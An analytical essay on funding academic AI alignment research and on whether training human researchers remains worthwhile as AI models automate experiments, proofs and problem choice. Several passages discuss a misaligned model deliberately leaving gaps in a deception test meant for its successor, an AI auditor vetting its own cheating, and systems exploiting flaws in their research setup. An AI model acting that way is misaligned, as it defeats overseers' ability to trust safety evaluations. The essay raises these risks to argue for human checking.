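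Sanders and Schneier argue that strong institutions are a better investment than individual stars because they outlast any one person. I find this persuasive for alignment, where many university groups depend on one professor. But more modest raises could help junior staff. A university that pays an assistant professor $150,000 could match a 63% premium for another $95,000 a year, which a donor could plausibly cover until she gets tenure. Companies probably offer alignment researchers a much larger premium now, so the raise would mainly help people who already wanted to stay.

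Sanders and Schneier also propose giving credit towards tenure for open-source software and public work, according to a summary on daily.dev. This costs almost nothing and would suit alignment researchers who publish tools as well as papers. Universities could also hire in subjects where companies compete less. Palmer (2026), in *Universities Are on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree*, describes rapidly growing demand for philosophers of AI, while the rest of the humanities job market may be bleaker than ever. AI companies recruit philosophers too, but philosophers need little computing power and so have one less reason to leave. However, they couldn't run most alignment experiments.

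*Posts in several countries.* In a survey of young scientists in the United States, reported in *Before the Exodus* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026), barely half thought they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points in six months. The share likely to stay in the United States fell by 21 points. The survey covered science generally, and people who say they might leave often don't, but universities in other countries have an unusually good chance to recruit.

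Spreading posts across countries protects a field much better against one government's cuts than against company offers. Toronto still lost Tsimerman to an American company, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A donor funding six professorships could place two in each of three countries. If one professor in a pair left, the other could take over her students and help choose her successor.

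## Is a generation of trained researchers still needed if AI systems do the research?

Even if a university keeps all its alignment professors, it might be training their students for work that AI systems do better. A student who starts a PhD in 2027 would graduate around 2033. By then, AI will probably design many of the field's experiments and write many of its proofs, even if transformative AI is decades away.

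Mathematicians faced this question first. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude completed a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. It took them about six weeks. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed a month earlier that people and AI together would prove it around 2050. The proof is about 17 million lines of code. A computer has checked all of it, but people have not yet had time to understand it.

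### How much of the research AI can do

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested whether models can choose good experiments in AI research. To separate this skill from programming, they had the model describe each experiment in words, while a second AI, the same one for every participant, wrote the code, ran it on a single specialised chip and reported the results. The first model then decided what to try next, until it had used 40 hours of chip time. The eight tasks included selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked under the same rules.

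The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each task, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, it would need about 17 hours of chip time to match what the expert achieved in 40. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert's. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

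These tasks came with a fixed problem and a clear score to improve, which researchers seldom have. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by half or slightly more, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. They also sorted 540 of the models' submissions by originality. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the human experts' submissions. Most of the experts combined known methods, as the better models did.

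Another difference matters more for alignment. The strongest experts first repeated the same experiment to measure how much the result varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Someone who tests whether a model is deceptive without repeating the test could easily mistake noise for evidence.

Unlike TasteVal, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can pick problems worth solving, at least in alignment and related work. It compared models' judgments about which of two AI safety research proposals was better with those of experienced researchers. The best model agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Another researcher would have agreed on an estimated 77%.

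The human figure of 77% is less impressive than it looks, because it comes from judgements the researchers made after discussion and felt sure about, on pairs where one proposal had scored much higher. Before they discussed the proposals, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time. If experienced people agree so little on what a good project is, it is hard to be confident that a university can teach students to recognise one.

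Models may quickly get better at judging research ideas. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, found that models barely beat chance at judging research pitches, but could learn to do it with extra training. Deciding where to look still seems to be a weak point. In *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026), the model Claude Sonnet 5.5 tried to work out the law behind a simulated system with three variables. It was hard to get the model to measure across the crucial range, but it found the true law in all ten trials in which it took measurements at three or more positions there.

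### What happens to the people

Scientists who use AI spend some of the time they save on checking its output. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that about 44% of them said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and collecting data, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Among those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking AI's output. A quarter of seven hours is an hour and three-quarters, so checking takes significant time, but much less than AI saves.

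The survey recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, says the survey also didn't measure whether the untested hypotheses were any good. He expects faster progress in fields where people can test ideas entirely on computers. Many alignment experiments can be done this way, so AI might take over more of the experiments in alignment than in biology.

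About half the scientists said that AI encouraged safer, more incremental projects in their own work. University alignment researchers already face that pressure because they need to publish. Scientists may also check AI output less than they should. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, analysed messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that they asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of requests. They may have checked some of the rest by other means.

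Young mathematicians have begun to doubt that they have a future in universities. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions, conducted in September and early October. Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said that the probability of their staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Someone who went from 95% to 90% sure of staying would count, so the figure doesn't show how many plan to leave. The survey spread through mailing lists and group chats, and worried people may have been more likely to answer it. But nearly all respondents answered before OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to open problems on 6 October, so opinion may have become more pessimistic since.

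Some of the written answers are more useful than the percentages. One respondent imagined an administrator choosing between $2,000 for a professor's use of AI and $40,000 a year for a postdoc. Another got started on a first paper because an older student needed someone to do a simple but tedious calculation. AI could do that calculation now, but the respondent gained a project and a mentor from it.

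Alignment could lose its apprenticeships in the same way. Students learn to judge evidence partly by running routine experiments and finding out why they went wrong. A supervisor under pressure to publish will give such work to an AI that does it overnight for a few hundred dollars. The group would produce more papers, but in ten years few people might be able to tell whether the papers were right. A department that wanted to prevent this would have to pay for student projects as teaching, even when it didn't need the results.

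Mathematicians can defend human research in a way that alignment researchers can't. Aougab (2026), in *Navigating the AI crisis*, rejects the idea that society should give its resources for mathematics to whatever produces the most truth, because he regards mathematics as a human practice by definition. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, similarly sees the loss of students as the real threat. But people want alignment research as a means to AI systems that do what they intend, not for its own sake. If AI could do the research better and people could rely on the results, there would be little reason to train anyone to do it.

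### Whether people could rely on the results

The Riemann proof shows one way people can rely on research that an AI helped produce. Alpöge and Claude wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check that each step follows from the last. The check works equally well whoever wrote the proof, so it doesn't depend on the author's honesty. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of an AI tool that correctly proves a weaker inequality than the one its user wanted.

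Most claims about alignment have no formal statement to check. For example, nobody can yet write "this model won't deceive its users" in Lean. Baig and colleagues point out that some alignment research forecasts risks from systems that don't exist yet, and that detecting deception depends on knowing what a model believes and intends. Experiments can provide evidence on these questions without settling them.

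An AI system that does alignment research may itself be misaligned. Suppose a company asks its best model to design a test for deception in its successor. A misaligned model could deliberately leave a gap that the successor can exploit, in a test that still looks thorough. An aligned model could leave the same gap by accident if similar training gave both models the same blind spot.

This circularity is already hard to avoid. Jaffe and Sherburn checked for cheating in TasteVal with an auditor built on Opus 5.5, which flagged none of the official submissions from the current leading models, including Opus 5.5 itself. People confirmed every case it did flag, so the remaining risk is cheating that it missed. There is no reason to think it missed much here, but a field that audited all its research this way would rely on the systems it was supposed to study.

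*AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects cases of AI in science and warns that a system may find it easier to exploit a flaw in its research setup than to do the research honestly. It concludes that human experts remain vital for telling a breakthrough from an exploit. That is reasonable for now, though human experts also miss things, and a panel of models from rival companies might catch more errors than a single professor. People would still have to decide how far to trust agreement among the models, since rival companies train their models on much of the same text.

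### Leaving research for AI to finish

A forum post, *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that a doctoral student can sensibly start a theoretical project that needs thirty years, even if AI will soon do most research. It reasons that future AI systems will be able to continue research that people have begun, and that people will direct them better in areas that somebody already understands. Partial progress made now therefore gives people more good directions to choose from. Without it, they would have to trust the AI's judgement about what to study. The post says this applies especially to basic theory of agents and decisions, which has little hope of practical use soon.

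The argument doesn't depend on transformative AI arriving late. If it is right, a professorship is worth more than the earlier calculation suggested. But the argument rests on three assumptions, and commenters on the post challenged all of them.

The first concerns who controls the AI. One commenter thought that a company's AI systems would pursue only research its leaders respected, so theorists should build their credibility. Another replied that outsiders can use models almost as good as the best ones, as they do today. That reply is weaker if companies stop selling their best models or keep most of their computing power for their own projects. Even the few months' lead that company researchers already have could matter a lot if progress speeds up.

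It also assumes that the research points in roughly the right direction. A flawed theory left behind by a student might lead a thousand AI systems to waste effort on it, or might entrench a mistake. In that case, a careful list of failed approaches could be more useful than an unfinished theory.

Finally, people need to be able to trust the AI that continues the work. One commenter objected that this AI would be misaligned, which would defeat the purpose. The objection is strongest where nobody can check the AI's output. It is safer to delegate work that people can check, such as a proof or an experiment they can repeat.

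Suppose each of the three assumptions independently has an even chance of holding. The unfinished research then keeps an eighth of the value it would have if all three were certain. This is close to the guess of one commenter, who thought short timelines made such work ten times less useful. Important research may still be worth doing at an eighth of its value, but the same commenter was right to ask what else the researcher could have done with the time. The alternative may have little value if the researcher can only do theory, but it could have far more if they are a good experimenter.

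This argument supports starting research more than it supports training a large number of people to finish it. It does support training some, because whoever developed a theory is probably best placed to notice when an AI has extended it in a useless direction.

### An invitation to mathematicians

Levine's survey, published in September 2026, is an example of how people and AI might divide alignment research. It explains problems in AI safety to mathematicians who know nothing about the subject. The main sections are organised by field of mathematics, and each ends with at least one open problem, for a total of eight. The survey is also linked to a growing online collection of more open problems.

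One of the eight grew out of a puzzle about cooperation. Two programs that can read each other's code play a game in which each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. A program called FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Six researchers, including Yudkowsky, proved in 2014 that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's proof seems to depend on the other's.

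The proof uses a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Let *P* be the statement that both programs cooperate, and let □*P* mean "there is a proof of *P*". If there is a proof of *P*, each program will find it and cooperate, which makes *P* true. Ordinary arithmetic can prove this implication, written □*P* → *P*. By Löb's theorem, whenever arithmetic proves □*P* → *P*, it also proves *P*. So a proof of *P* exists, and both programs find it and cooperate.

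FairBot has unlimited time to search for proofs, but a real program would have to stop at some point. Andrew Critch published a version that considers only proofs up to a set length and showed that two copies cooperate if the limit is high enough. The open problem is how high the limit has to be.

Another problem involves a system trained to collect a coin that always sits at the right-hand end of a video game level. The system may learn to go to the coin or simply to move right, and nobody can tell which until the coin moves. Suppose the trainers put the coin in a random place in a small share of games. The problem is to find the probability that a simple network still learns to move right, given that share, the network's size and how it represents the game. Mathematicians haven't solved this even for a network with two hidden units.

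AI systems did much of the work on the survey. Claude Opus 4 summarised about 100 papers and drafted the sections, which Levine edited extensively. One night in July 2026, while Levine slept, another Claude model wrote roughly 200 pages of open problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then checked whether the problems were unsolved, clearly stated and plausibly relevant to safety. Those that passed became the starting list for the online collection. During this check, GPT-5.6 Sol also found a gap in Critch's published proof and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's assumptions, and other researchers have since proved a version of it in Lean. A companion site, the AI Safety Formalization Atlas, collects machine-checked proofs and gives verdicts on submitted solutions.

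AI proposed problems, screened them and found an error that specialists had missed, and software such as Lean can check the answers. Levine decided how to structure the survey and what the mathematics was for, which is to make AI systems easier to understand, steer and cooperate with. Those decisions are harder to check than any proof. FairBot's cooperation can be proved from its definition, but no present AI system decides what to do by searching for proofs about its opponent's code. Lean can't check whether we can learn anything about real systems from a theorem about FairBot, so someone has to judge that.

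A proposal on the funding site Manifund, *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, says that theoretical AI safety currently lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks proofs. If that is right, faster proofs alone won't help much, and the field needs people, or much better AI, to turn philosophical questions into mathematical ones.

The programme also lets alignment recruit people who already have university posts. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) name AI safety as a promising source of jobs for mathematicians, and one respondent to the survey of young mathematicians was considering moving into it. As AI takes over more of their old work, mathematicians may be easier to recruit into alignment than they would have been a few years ago.

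### What people would still be trained to do

Choosing research problems looks like the remaining human job that AI is most likely to take over, because models are improving at it and human experts aren't very consistent. But part of the job is deciding which risks matter most to the people who would bear them, and it isn't obvious that anyone would want to delegate that to AI.

Human researchers will be needed to judge evidence for longer if AI systems remain hard to trust. This work requires someone who knows what a control group is for, has seen experiments fail, and whose income doesn't depend on the answer. Summerfield and colleagues found these qualities missing from early research on AI scheming.

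*Teaching* depends on the other roles, since there is no point in training teachers for a subject nobody needs. Etingof and Gerovitch expect mathematics to keep its teachers because students are social and universities are slow to change. They also note that donors have endowed many posts specifically for mathematics, so universities generally can't spend the money on anything else. An endowed chair in alignment would have the same protection.

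*Advising governments* means explaining evidence to people who have to act on it. A minister deciding whether a company may release a model can't rely only on the company's AI to explain the risks. She needs advisers she can question and who understand enough to tell her when the AI's explanation is wrong.

Some researchers already work to hold AI developers to account. In September 2026, METR published a summary of its evaluation of whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic (METR, 2026). METR had access for ten business days and was not paid. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. The summary did not assess whether the model was aligned. More trained researchers would improve such evaluations, but the company or the law determines how much time evaluators get and whether they may publish. A government that wants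 real scrutiny has to provide both the experts and the power to secure those conditions.

These jobs need fewer people than running experiments does, but those people need deeper knowledge. People mostly acquire that knowledge by doing research, so a PhD could remain the right training even if nobody needed the thesis. Universities would have to assess PhD students differently. Etingof and Gerovitch recommend relying more on talks, discussion and oral exams, because a paper no longer shows what its author understands.

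### The case that the training is already obsolete

A sceptic would say that all this describes AI in 2026, while a student who starts a six-year PhD in 2027 will finish in 2033. If the quality of AI's experimental results kept doubling every 14.6 months, it would rise about thirtyfold in that time. The gap in judging proposals is 17 percentage points, and Baig and colleagues themselves think future models could close it. By 2033 an AI might choose problems, design experiments and detect other models' errors better than any graduate. The remaining human jobs would then be largely a formality, with people signing reports they could neither have written nor properly check.

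Getting this wrong would also harm students most. A student could lose most of her twenties to unneeded training, while a donor who funds an unnecessary professorship loses only some money. One respondent to the mathematicians' survey worried less about getting a tenure-track job than about whether they would have anything of value to contribute in it five or ten years from now. Senior academics who urge young people to enter the field already have secure posts, so students have reason to discount their advice.

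Much of this is persuasive, especially as an argument against training thousands of people to run experiments. Extrapolating any trend for six years is risky, but a student who expects to spend her career doing what doctoral students do today will probably be disappointed.

The argument against training researchers is weaker if transformative AI takes decades, because something must have delayed it. AI might remain poor at some essential part of research, which people would still have to do. Governments might restrict the most capable systems and need inspectors and advisers who understand them. Or companies might have the systems but be unable to show that they are safe enough to use, and so need alignment researchers even more than they do now. The main exception is a world in which AI does excellent research but factories, laboratories and laws change too slowly for it to transform much.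 In that world, alignment researchers could be unnecessary for decades.

If transformative AI arrives in 2030 instead, the student won't have finished, and her training will have been largely wasted whatever AI can do by then. Automation therefore weakens the case for a discipline less than it first appears to. It mostly reduces the number of people worth training, and it makes the ability to check work done by other people and by AI more important than the ability to produce more.
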